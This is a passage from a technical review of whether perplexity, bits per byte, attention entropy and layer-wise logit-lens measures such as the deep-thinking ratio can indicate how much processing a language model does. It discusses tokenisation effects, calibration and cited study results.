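The calculations so far assume that a model gives a text one probability. In fact, it gives probabilities to sequences of tokens, and many sequences can spell the same text. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, give the example of a vocabulary that contains "a", "ab", "b", "c", "ca" and "cab". The word "cab" can then be a single token, or it can be "ca" and "b", "c" and "ab", or three separate letters. The probability of the text is the sum over all these sequences:

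$$P(\text{text}) = \sum_{T \,\text{spells the text}} P(T)$$

The usual calculation includes only the default, or canonical, token sequence that the tokeniser produces for a text. The model also gives some probability to other sequences that spell the same text, so the calculation overstates the total surprisal. Converting the result to bits per byte doesn't fix the error. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) shows that, for the same reason, the canonical probabilities of all possible texts can add up to less than 1. One remedy is to rule out the other sequences and rescale the probabilities of the canonical ones. Another is to include the other sequences in the sum.

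The number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the text, so researchers have to estimate the sum. A common method is importance sampling. It draws sequences $T_k$ at random from a simpler distribution $Q$ and averages the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$P(\text{text}) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{P(T_k)}{Q(T_k)}$$

Dividing by $Q$ corrects for the fact that the method draws some sequences more often than others.

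Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, tested the effect of including alternative tokenisations of the same text, using models they had trained on English and German news. They calculated perplexity per word, not per token, so that tokenisations of different lengths would be comparable. Including the alternatives made little difference on news, where English perplexity fell from 22.62 to 22.56. On summaries of scientific papers, it fell from 179.2 to 175.9, or 1.9%. Because perplexity is the exponential of average surprisal, this is a reduction of only 0.4% in total surprisal.

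Chirkova and colleagues measured the effect for two other models, GPT-2 and the multilingual BLOOM, by drawing 30 tokenisations of each text. Bits per character usually fell by less than 0.5%, but they fell more for text unlike the training data and for languages less common in it.

| Text | Model | Reduction in bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| News | GPT-2 | 0.30% |
| Wikipedia | GPT-2 | 0.45% |
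| Twitter posts | GPT-2 | 1.56% |
| Transcribed speeches | GPT-2 | 1.99% |
| French | BLOOM | 0.10% |
| Urdu | BLOOM | 1.00% |
| Basque | BLOOM | 1.31% |
| Python code | BLOOM | 0.56% |
| C++ code | BLOOM | 0.98% |

For about 90% of the words in the Wikipedia text, their method chose the default tokenisation more than 99.9% of the time. The exceptions were mostly long, rare words such as "temnospondyls".

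In *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024), Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues found a far larger effect. Their algorithm builds up the text one byte at a time and keeps only the most probable token sequences that match it so far. On 4,000 bytes of Wikipedia text, it reduced Llama-3.2-1B's score from 0.76 to 0.64 bits per byte. The reductions for four models ranged from 16% to 19%. They explain that the most likely tokenisation is often not the default one.

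This result is hard to reconcile with the others. The reduction for Llama-3.2-1B is about 500 bits over 4,000 bytes, while Chirkova and colleagues' figure for Wikipedia would give only about 20. The two teams used different models, but *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) also finds that the default sequence has most of a text's probability, and that much of the rest belongs to sequences almost identical to it. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) converts OLMo2-1B into a model that predicts characters and gets nearly the same bits per character as the original. An effect of 1% or less is therefore a better assumption for ordinary English, but unusual text and poorly served languages are worth checking separately.

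The place where a prompt ends can matter much more. Vieira and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The model gave the next token, "one" with a space in front, a probability of 0.98. When they moved that space to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 0.0000005, because GPT-2's training data rarely contained a separate space token followed by a word without its own space. The change raises the token's surprisal from 0.02 to 14.5 nats, which alone would multiply the perplexity of a ten-token answer by more than four. Anyone who measures perplexity on reference answers, as Shang and colleagues did, therefore has to check how the prompt and the answer join.

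### Spaces move surprisal between words

The way tokenisers handle spaces can also distort word probabilities. Most attach a space to the start of a word, not to its end, so a model doesn't predict that a word has ended until it predicts the next one. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) illustrates this with "I was a matron in France" and "I was a mat in France". GPT-2's tokeniser splits "matron" into "mat" and "ron". Because "matron" starts with the token for "mat", the usual calculation can never give it a higher probability than "mat", even though "matron" makes far more sense in the sentence.

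The missing surprisal appears at the next word. After "I was a mat", the model expects "ron", which makes "in" look surprising. Oh and Schuler correct this by moving the probability of each space to the word before it. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derived the same correction independently:

$$p(\text{word}\mid\text{context}) = p(\text{its tokens}\mid\text{context}) \times \frac{p(\text{a new word starts}\mid\text{context, word})}{p(\text{a new word starts}\mid\text{context})}$$

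The probability that a new word starts is the sum of the probabilities of the end-of-text marker and all tokens that begin with a space.

Suppose a model gives "mat" a probability of 0.01 and the next word, "in", a probability of 0.1. After "mat", the model gives only a 20% chance to the start of a new word, while a new word is almost certain at the boundaries before "mat" and after "in". The correction lowers the probability of "mat" to 0.002 and raises that of "in" to 0.5. Their product stays at 0.001, so the correction barely changes the perplexity of a whole text, but it moves 1.6 nats of surprisal from "in" to "mat".

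This matters for research that compares surprisal with reading times word by word. Pimentel and Meister found that the correction slightly improved predictions of reading times across four datasets, although the change was significant for only a few individual models. Oh and Schuler found that it made predictions worse on two of the same datasets. They suspect the results differ because the teams' regressions controlled for different things. The correction also reduced the extra reading time that surprisal predicts for some misleading sentences. In one of these, "turned" follows "room", where the models give a comma a high probability, and the correction moves part of the surprisal from "turned" to "room".

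The tokeniser also affects output entropy. Next-token entropy covers only the first piece of the next word, so it is usually lower than the entropy of the whole word. *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* (2025) estimates whole-word entropy by sampling tokens from the model until a word ends.

### Token-by-token profiles don't line up

Plots of surprisal against token number aren't directly comparable between models with different tokenisers. One tokeniser might keep a word whole, giving a single value of 5 nats, while another splits it in two, giving 4.5 nats and then 0.5. The second plot shows a drop within the word that the first doesn't, even though the word's total surprisal is the same in both. The hundredth token may also fall in a different sentence in each plot.

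*Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Shim, 2025) compares how output entropy falls as models get more context. It counts the context in each model's own tokens, so 600 tokens cover different amounts of text for Llama, Qwen and a smaller DeepSeek model. The texts are in English, and on WikiText-2, an English dataset, Llama's and Qwen's token counts differ by only 3.5%. That difference is too small to explain the paper's main result, in which the average entropy on James Joyce's *Ulysses* after 600 tokens was 0.2 bits for Llama and 3.7 bits for Qwen. The same method could be badly misleading in Hindi or Japanese.

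Researchers can compare two models more safely by adding up each model's surprisals over the same stretches of text, such as whole words or sentences, and correcting for the spaces at the ends. *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (2024) proposes a more general solution, converting the token model into a character model first. Researchers can then calculate the surprisal of any stretch of text, even one that starts in the middle of a token.

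### Bits per byte still reflects the tokeniser

Researchers often call bits per byte independent of the tokeniser. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, argue that this is wrong, using models that have learned nothing. An untrained model gives roughly equal probability to every token in its vocabulary. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, each token costs $\log_2 V$ bits, so

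$$\text{BPB} = \frac{N}{B}\,\log_2 V$$

A larger vocabulary increases the bits needed per token but reduces the number of tokens. For example, a model that assigns every token equal probability needs 15 bits per token with a 32,768-entry vocabulary. If tokens average 4 bytes, that is 15/4, or 3.75 bits per byte. With 262,144 entries and an average of 4.5 bytes, it is 18/4.5, or 4.00. On English web text, Schaeffer and Koyejo found the lowest score at a vocabulary of about 24,000. The lowest score was at 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian. Two published tokenisers with the same vocabulary size of 200,000 differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any training, because one of them can merge several words into a single token.

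The scores differ because a tokeniser is itself fitted to data. It gives common strings their own tokens, so even a model that picks tokens uniformly at random is more likely to produce common text. Bits per byte correctly measures how well the tokeniser and model together predict a text, but it can't separate their contributions.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no measure can avoid this problem without creating another. Ideally, a measure would give the best score only to the true distribution of text, the same score to any two systems that make the same predictions, and the same score to all untrained models. But untrained models with different tokenisers usually make different predictions, and a measure that meets the first condition must distinguish between them, so it can't give them all the same score. Bits per byte doesn't meet the third condition. Subtracting each tokeniser's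 untrained score does, but then two systems with identical predictions can get different scores.

A proposed alternative, unigram-normalized loss, divides each token's probability by how common that token is. It equals the model's improvement in bits per byte over a baseline that uses only token frequencies, multiplied by the average number of bytes per token. Multiplying by that average makes the loss depend on the token count again. Earlier researchers had defended this loss by showing a correlation of 0.989 with bits per character across 56 training runs. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that almost all of this correlation came from differences in model size, and that it fell to 0.057 after they removed the average for each size.

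A lower score in bits per byte may not mean better answers either. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared models with the same layers and training documents but 85 different tokenisers. The strongest correlation between bits per byte and test scores was −0.30, on a set of mathematics problems. To find out why, they split the surprisal of a correct multiple-choice answer into the surprisal of giving any of the listed options and the surprisal of choosing the right one among them. In 49 trained models, changing the tokeniser mostly affected the first part, which does not affect accuracy.

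### The tokeniser also changes attention entropy

A tokeniser determines the number of tokens, *N*, that a head can attend to, and therefore the head's maximum entropy, log *N*. It also determines which pieces of text the head's weights refer to. Suppose a head puts all its weight on a word that is a single token, so its entropy is 0. If another tokeniser splits the word into three tokens and the head attends to them equally, its entropy is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, even though it still attends only to that word.

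In general, let $w_j$ be the total weight on word $j$, and $H_j$ the entropy of how that weight is divided among the word's pieces. Then

$$H_{\text{tokens}} = H_{\text{words}} + \sum_j w_j H_j$$

When a word is split into three pieces, its $H_j$ is at most ln 3, so splitting a word that has 30% of the attention weight adds at most 0.33 nats to the attention entropy. The split adds nothing if the head attends to only one of the pieces.

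Finer tokenisation can therefore raise attention entropy while lowering perplexity. In the example at the start of this section, going from 100 to 130 tokens reduces perplexity from 7.4 to 4.7 and raises the maximum attention entropy by ln 1.3, or 0.26 nats. The extra tokens also add at least 30% to the arithmetic for the text if the models are otherwise the same size. If both measures tracked effort, the lower perplexity would mean that the 130-token model is doing less work, while the higher maximum entropy would mean that it might be doing more.

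Dividing the entropy by log *N* doesn't remove the tokeniser's effect. A head that attends equally to four of 1,000 single-token words has a normalized entropy of 0.20. If the tokeniser splits every word into three pieces and the head attends equally to the twelve pieces of those four words, the normalized entropy rises to ln 12/ln 3,000, or 0.31.

Adding up the weights within each word before calculating entropy removes the second term of the formula, but the tokeniser can still affect the first because softmax gives each token its own share of the weight. If two single-token words match a query equally well, each gets half the weight and the entropy is 0.69 nats. If one of them is split into three pieces that each match as well as the other word, it gets 75% of the weight and the entropy over words falls to 0.56 nats. A word in three pieces also has three positions from which a head attends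 to earlier text, so researchers have to decide whether to use the entropy at the last position, the average or the sum.

Attention entropy has no conversion as simple as bits per byte. The total surprisal of a text means the same thing under any tokeniser, but attention weights have no equivalent total because they always sum to 1.

### Comparisons that still work

The total log-probability of a text can be compared between models if they score exactly the same characters after the same context. Both scores should either include the end-of-text marker or leave it out, and any limit on the context should be set in bytes or characters. Bits per byte divides this total by the text's length in bytes, which is the same for every model, so it ranks models in the same order on that text. For more precision, researchers can also include the probabilities of other token sequences that spell the same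 text.

Differences between tokenisers also don't affect rankings of inputs within one model, but perplexity can still be lower for inputs that the tokeniser splits into many short tokens. Suppose a model reads two texts of 100 bytes each. One is ordinary prose, with 20 tokens and a total surprisal of 60 nats. The other is full of rare names, with 50 tokens and a total surprisal of 100 nats.

| Text | Perplexity | Bits per byte |
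|---|---|---|
| Prose | 20.1 | 0.87 |
| Rare names | 7.4 | 1.44 |

The prose is harder to predict by perplexity, but the names are harder by bits per byte. The two measures give the same ranking if the texts have the same number of bytes per token. Shang and colleagues compared instructions by the perplexity of the same answer, which meets this condition if the tokeniser splits the answer the same way each time.

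## Once rescaled, do the two numbers measure effort?

If rescaling removed the effects of tokenisers on perplexity, and of prompt length and architecture on attention entropy, both numbers could be compared between models. Perplexity would still measure how well a model predicts a text, and attention entropy would still measure how widely its attention heads spread their weights. Neither is an amount of processing, so using them to measure effort requires a further argument.

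### Predictability and computation

Six random digits, with one token each, have a perplexity of 10 at best. A program that ignores its input and gives every digit a probability of 0.1 does as well as the largest language model.

In the sum 487,216 + 312,788 = 800,004, the first digit of the answer is 8 and not 7 because a carry starts in the last column and passes through all the others. A model that writes the answer from left to right has to work this out before it writes the first digit. If it can add, it might give each digit a probability of 0.99, for a perplexity of 1.01. It would get about the same perplexity for copying 800,004 from the line above.

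| Six digits to predict | Model that can add | Model that can't add |
|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 10 | 10 |
| Answer to the sum | 1.01 | 10 |
| Copy of the line above | 1.01 | 1.01 |

In this illustration, a perplexity of 10 can mean that there was nothing to compute or that the model failed to compute the answer. A perplexity of 1.01 can follow a long calculation or a simple copy. Bits per byte would give the same pattern, because all three strings have the same length.

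*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related distinction between random and structural information. A file of randomly generated passwords has high entropy, but a model can learn almost nothing from it. The distinction depends on the predictor. A good pseudorandom generator computes its output from a short secret seed, yet no efficient program without the seed can predict that output better than chance. A text can therefore be easy to compute and still have maximum surprisal for a language model.

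Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of structural information called epiplexity, which they estimate roughly from the area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss. Epiplexity measures how much a model learns from a dataset, so it can't show how hard a trained model works on one input. *Multiple Token Divergence* also proposes a replacement for next-token loss, because next-token loss fails to capture the complexity of reasoning.

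Perplexity can change even when the model's processing stays the same. After all the layers have run, software often divides the model's final scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, a temperature of 0.5 raises "yes" to 0.84 and lowers its surprisal from 0.36 to 0.17.

### Confidence and correctness

Perplexity combines how often a model is right with how confident it is. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, separate the two with a simplified model that answers yes-or-no questions. If it is right on a share $a$ of them and always gives its own answer a probability of $c$, then

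$$\log \text{PPL} = -a\log c-(1-a)\log(1-c)$$

A model that is right 70% of the time with a confidence of 0.7 has a perplexity of 1.84. One that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.95 has a higher perplexity, 1.90, although it makes fewer mistakes. Each mistake adds 3.0 nats to the second model's total loss, compared with 1.2 for the first. The second model would need an accuracy of about 81% to match the first model's perplexity.

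Veličković and colleagues also trained a small transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy of the model every 100 training steps. On new strings of familiar lengths, perplexity predicted accuracy very well, with a correlation of −0.94 between log-perplexity and accuracy across the saved copies. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. This is a problem for detecting overload, which is most likely on unusually long or difficult inputs.

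Models can also answer a question wrongly with high certainty even when they can answer it correctly in another setting. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model answered correctly in every sample. They then asked the same questions in a different setting, such as a child asking for help with a school project, and kept those the model now got wrong. They measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the difference between that probability and the next most likely token's, and how much sampled answers varied in meaning.

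For each measure, one study chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still fell on the confident side of that threshold. These confident errors overlapped across settings more than chance would predict. For Mistral on one set of trivia questions, the overlap between two settings was 28%, compared with 5% for random selections of errors.

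A model can give a wrong answer with low perplexity, so low perplexity on its own answer doesn't show that it handled the question well. Such errors don't prove that low perplexity fails to measure effort, because the model may have done little work to produce them. Shang and colleagues scored the correct answer instead, but a correct answer can have high perplexity even when the model gives it in response to another prompt.

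### Post-training changes confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the questions where it is 70% confident. Base models, which have only been trained to predict text, are often well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the training objective. If a model is 70% confident on a set of yes-or-no questions but right on only 60%, its average surprisal is 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce that to 0.673, an easy improvement that training should make.

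Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, has other objectives. Nakkiran and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They sampled several answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. Base models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but instruction-tuned models and base models that reasoned step by step were not. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that calibration requires a model to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer. That is difficult when the answer depends on reasoning it has yet to do.

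*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) likewise describes damage to calibration from post-training, and cites work that attributes it to instruction tuning and synthetic training data. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. But *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) uses a model's token-level confidence as a training reward, and reports better calibration without losing accuracy.

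A base model and its assistant version usually share a tokeniser and an architecture, so none of the earlier corrections would affect the difference between them. If the assistant's perplexity on its own answers is lower, that may reflect greater confidence rather than less effort.

### Averages hide the tokens that matter

Averaging can make even well-calibrated probabilities misleading. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, examined a task in which a model must find a number in a long document. Most of the expected answer is a set phrase that repeats the question, and only a few tokens give the number. Perplexity on those tokens closely followed accuracy, while perplexity on the rest was almost unrelated to it.

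To find such tokens in ordinary text, Fang and colleagues compare each token's probability given the full text with its probability given only a short stretch before it:

$$\text{LSD}(x_i)=\log P(x_i\mid\text{full context})-\log P(x_i\mid\text{short context})$$

A token counts as a key token if its long-short difference (LSD) is above 2 and its log-probability with the full context is above −2. For example, a token that goes from a probability of 0.05 to 0.9 has an LSD of 2.9 and qualifies. One that goes from 0.005 to 0.1 has an LSD of 3.0, but its log-probability is only −2.3, so the method excludes it as hard to predict in any context. LongPPL is perplexity on the key tokens alone.

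Fang and colleagues calculated several models' perplexity on 50 government reports and correlated it with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. Lower perplexity is better, so a useful measure should correlate negatively and strongly with the scores.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| All tokens, weighted by benefit from long context | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
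| Key tokens only (LongPPL) | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

In 10,000 sequences from the same collection of reports, *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) classified only 1.42% of tokens as key tokens. If a model's surprisal rose by 3 nats on every key token, its average surprisal would rise by just 0.043 nats and its perplexity by about 4%.

Veličković and colleagues prove that an error can have almost no effect on the average. Their theorem covers transformers with common position encodings that always output the most likely token. If such a model can confidently copy a certain sequence of bits at any length, then once the sequence is long enough, there is another that the model copies incorrectly with almost the same perplexity. Changing one bit in a very long string barely affects the model's predictions, so when given the changed string, it still writes the original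 and gets one bit wrong. If the loss is 10 nats on that bit and 0.001 nats on each of 999 others, the perplexity is 1.011.

LongPPL avoids most of this averaging, but it measures how well a model uses distant text, not how much work the model does to use it. It also needs a second model with good long-context abilities to choose the tokens, because it stopped distinguishing between models when each model chose its own. Its advantage may not extend to short texts. In a comparison of step-by-step reasoning strategies on Gemma-3 4B, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.82 for ordinary perplexity and about 0.6 for LongPPL.

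### Does attention explain what a model does?

The case against attention entropy begins with a dispute over attention weights. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the words that get the most attention are responsible for a model's output. They mainly used models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word.

"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with two direct measures of a word's importance: how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word, and how much it changes when the word is removed. The weights agreed only modestly with either. On film reviews, the rank correlation with the first measure was 0.37. Shuffling the weights among the words often made little difference to the output. In one negative film review, the median change was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The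 paper also showed that a very different set of weights could often give nearly the same output.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing the weights afterwards breaks an important connection between them. They also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. They trained models with uniform attention weights to test whether the tasks needed attention. The table shows F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1.

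| Task | Learned attention | Uniform attention |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.775 | 0.706 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the news task can't settle the dispute because it barely needs attention. On tasks where attention helped, they found evidence that the weights are meaningful. They gave the original model's attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes task, the simpler network scored 0.753 with those weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with uniform weights.

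Serrano and Smith (2019) argued in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that attention "noisily predicts" which parts of a text matter but isn't a safe guide to them. Later work hasn't reached a general answer. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) cites an argument that the answer depends heavily on the task. *Order in the Court* (2021) cites other researchers who asked why anyone should rely on attention when more direct measures of importance exist.

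Attention entropy is a weaker measure than the attention weights themselves, because it discards which word each weight belongs to. Shuffling the weights among the words therefore never changes the entropy, though in the diabetes task it often changed the prediction for patients who had the disease. In the news task, uniform weights have the highest possible entropy, but using them barely hurt the model's performance. These experiments used much simpler models than today's transformers, but shuffling leaves entropy unchanged in any attention head. Even if attention weights explained a model's output perfectly, they would identify the words that mattered, not how much work the model did on them.

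### What happens to the information a head reads

An attention weight is only one factor in how much a token contributes to a head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output at position $i$ as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the weight on token $j$ and $f(x_j)$ is the vector that the head reads from it. They propose measuring the length of $\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)$ instead of the weight alone.

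In BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words, the markers that separate passages get very large attention weights. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these markers contribute little to the output because their vectors are short. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the markers and −0.06 for ordinary words. This fits the idea that the markers act like attention sinks, which a head attends to when no other token has useful information for it.

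Multiplying each attention weight by the length of its token's vector can change the entropy considerably. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and their vectors have lengths of 0.1, 2 and 2. The entropy of the weights is 0.39, or about 1.5 effective tokens. Multiplying weights by lengths gives contributions of 0.09, 0.1 and 0.1. Once these are rescaled to sum to 1, their entropy is 1.10, or about three effective tokens. This correction still ignores direction, and two equally large contributions that point in opposite directions cancel out, adding nothing to the hidden state.

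Attention entropy also omits the feedforward step. In the original transformer design, the attention step in each layer has four weight matrices of size $d \times d$, and the feedforward step has two of size $d \times 4d$. The feedforward step therefore has two thirds of the layer's weights and does two thirds of the arithmetic that doesn't depend on text length. A head that divides its attention evenly between two digits has an entropy of 0.69 whether the model has to add the digits, multiply them or repeat them. Once the head has brought the digits together, later feedforward steps can do the calculation. They can affect entropy only indirectly, by changing what heads in later layers attend to.

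### What the defence can claim

The case for the two measures is stronger within one model, when the type of task and the length of the input stay fixed. There is evidence that they can follow difficulty under these conditions, and both take little compute and no training. Attention entropy rose at every level of Shang and colleagues' arithmetic problems. They report controlling input length, although they describe that control in two conflicting ways. Perplexity closely followed accuracy on bit strings of familiar lengths. In Simhi and colleagues' experiments, models were generally more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones, despite the exceptions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that models with lower perplexity on short texts consistently do better on short tasks, although that is a comparison between models.

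This evidence supports only a modest use of the two measures. Suppose a researcher has 200 arithmetic problems with the same format and number of tokens, and knows how hard each one is. If attention entropy correctly orders 100 of them by difficulty, the researcher can reasonably use it to rank the other 100 for that model. It should also rank them better than an obvious alternative, such as counting the operations in each problem.

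That result would justify saying that one problem is probably harder for the model than another, but not that a problem with twice the entropy is twice as hard. It also wouldn't justify applying the ranking to essays. The researcher would have to repeat the test for another model or after further training, because the relation can reverse, as it did for perplexity between DeepSeek-R1-70B and GPT-OSS-20B. Nor would the result show that the model did more processing on the harder problems, since it might settle on a wrong answer to a hard problem sooner than it reaches the right answer to an easy one. Testing whether it did more processing requires a record of what happens between the first layer and the last.

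## Can effort be read from how a prediction changes from layer to layer?

Researchers most often track what happens between a model's first and last layers by getting a prediction from each layer. These predictions show how early the model settles on its answer, but this method requires extracting predictions from layers that don't normally make them.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A transformer turns only its last hidden state into next-token probabilities. It rescales the hidden state (a step called normalization), multiplies it by the output matrix $W_U$, and applies the softmax. The logit lens, which dates from 2020, does the same to the hidden state $h_\ell$ after any layer $\ell$:

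$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

"Logits" are the scores that go into the softmax. The method needs no training. It can work because each layer adds an update to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so an early hidden state may already point toward the token the model eventually predicts.

However, training only requires the last hidden state to work with the output matrix. Earlier layers can hold the same information in a different form, which later layers then convert. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls this representational drift, and reports that the logit lens gave implausible predictions for some model families. A late change in the logit-lens prediction could therefore mean either that the model has only just computed the answer or that it has only just converted an answer that was already there.

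The tuned lens, which the same paper introduced, adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h_\ell + A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ to make the prediction match the model's final output as closely as possible, while the model stays fixed. In tests on models with up to 20 billion parameters, these predictions had much lower perplexity than those of the logit lens and tended to approach the final output smoothly.

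Because the correction is trained to match the model's final output, it can learn to predict that output from information in an early hidden state that the model's own layers haven't used yet. The tuned lens may therefore show the prediction settling too early, while the logit lens may show it settling too late. The risk for the tuned lens is limited because the correction is linear, so it can't compute much by itself, and because *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* found that the features with the most influence on the lens also influence the model. The results also depend on how well the lens was trained, and Riccio and Maturo report that a 2025 revision of the paper describes the publicly released tuned lenses as severely undertrained.

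### The deep-thinking ratio

Chen and colleagues reduce the logit-lens predictions for a whole answer to a single number. For each token that the model generates, they compare every layer's prediction with that of the last layer, $p_L$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$D_\ell = H\!\left(\frac{p_L + p_\ell}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_L) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_\ell)$$

Here $H$ is Shannon entropy. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 when two predictions are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. Chen and colleagues don't state the base, but they tried a threshold of 0.75, which would be pointless with natural logarithms because the maximum would be 0.69.

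A token settles at the first layer where the divergence is no more than a threshold $g$, set to 0.5. It counts as a deep-thinking token if it settles at layer $\lceil \rho L \rceil$ or later, where $L$ is the number of layers and $\rho$ is 0.85. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of an answer's tokens that are deep-thinking tokens.

In a model with 10 layers, $\lceil 8.5 \rceil = 9$, so only tokens that settle at layer 9 or 10 count. The table gives invented divergences for two tokens.

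| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "and" | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |
| "13" | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0 |

The model's prediction of "and" settles at layer 3, while its prediction of "13" settles at layer 9, which makes "13" a deep-thinking token. If 3 of the 20 tokens in an answer are deep-thinking tokens, the ratio is 0.15.

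The threshold is lenient. If the last layer is certain of one token, the divergence drops to 0.5 once an earlier layer gives that token a probability of about 0.29, and that layer can still favor another token. The settling depth also depends only on the first crossing. Chen and colleagues describe taking the smallest divergence so far at each layer as a strict notion of settling, but this doesn't change where the first crossing happens. A prediction that comes close to the final one at layer 3, moves away, and returns at layer 9 has a settling depth of 3, so the ratio misses some of the revision it is supposed to capture.

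By the formula, raising $g$ or $\rho$ can only lower the ratio. A higher $g$ lets tokens settle sooner, and a higher $\rho$ leaves fewer layers that count as late. Chen and colleagues reverse the effect of $\rho$ in their discussion. In a test on one model and one benchmark, the relation between the ratio and accuracy stayed positive for every $\rho$ from 0.8 to 0.95, but weakened when $g$ was 0.25.

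One example from Chen and colleagues suggests that settling depth responds to computation. In an answer from GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model with 36 layers, words like "and" and "is" settled early, while tokens after "+" or "=" settled late. The result "13" settled late when it first appeared and earlier when the model repeated it. Perplexity could miss this difference because it can be the same for calculating a number and copying it. However, this is only one answer, which they chose as an illustration.

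### How well does the ratio predict accuracy?

Chen and colleagues tested the ratio the same way they tested answer length, using eight model variants and four benchmarks and dividing the answers for each of the 32 combinations into five bins. The table shows the average correlation with accuracy. Self-certainty measures how far the model's output probabilities are from uniform.

| Measure | Average correlation | Negative correlations (of 32) |
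|---|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 | 2 |
| Self-certainty | 0.605 | 3 |
| Negative output entropy | 0.571 | 4 |
| Average log-probability | 0.527 | 5 |
| Negative perplexity | 0.219 | 10 |
| Answer length | −0.594 | 29 |

The deep-thinking ratio did best, but not by much. It had a higher correlation than self-certainty, which needs only the final output, in 20 of the 32 combinations. Even preferring the shorter answer would have given an average correlation of 0.594.

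The result for perplexity looks wrong. Negative perplexity always rises with average log-probability, so the two measures rank the answers identically and should put the same answers in the same bins. Yet for GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting on AIME 2025, the correlation with accuracy is 0.455 for log-probability and −0.795 for negative perplexity. The change of scale alone can't explain a gap that large, so one of the figures probably reflects an error or an unexplained difference in method. This also casts doubt on the reversal between DeepSeek-R1-70B and GPT-OSS-20B, since log-probability correlates positively with accuracy in both. However, the correlation for log-probability does reverse between some models. On HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, it was 0.879 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and −0.803 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking.

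Length may explain part of the ratio's success. Chen and colleagues show two answers by GPT-OSS-120B to the same geometry problem. The correct one has 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, and the wrong one has 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%. The wrong answer has the lower ratio but contains more than five times as many deep-thinking tokens (about 3,850, compared with about 710), so whether the model worked harder on the correct answer or the wrong one depends on whether effort is measured by the ratio or the total. Chen and colleagues don't report a comparison of answers of equal length, which would show whether the ratio adds any information beyond length.

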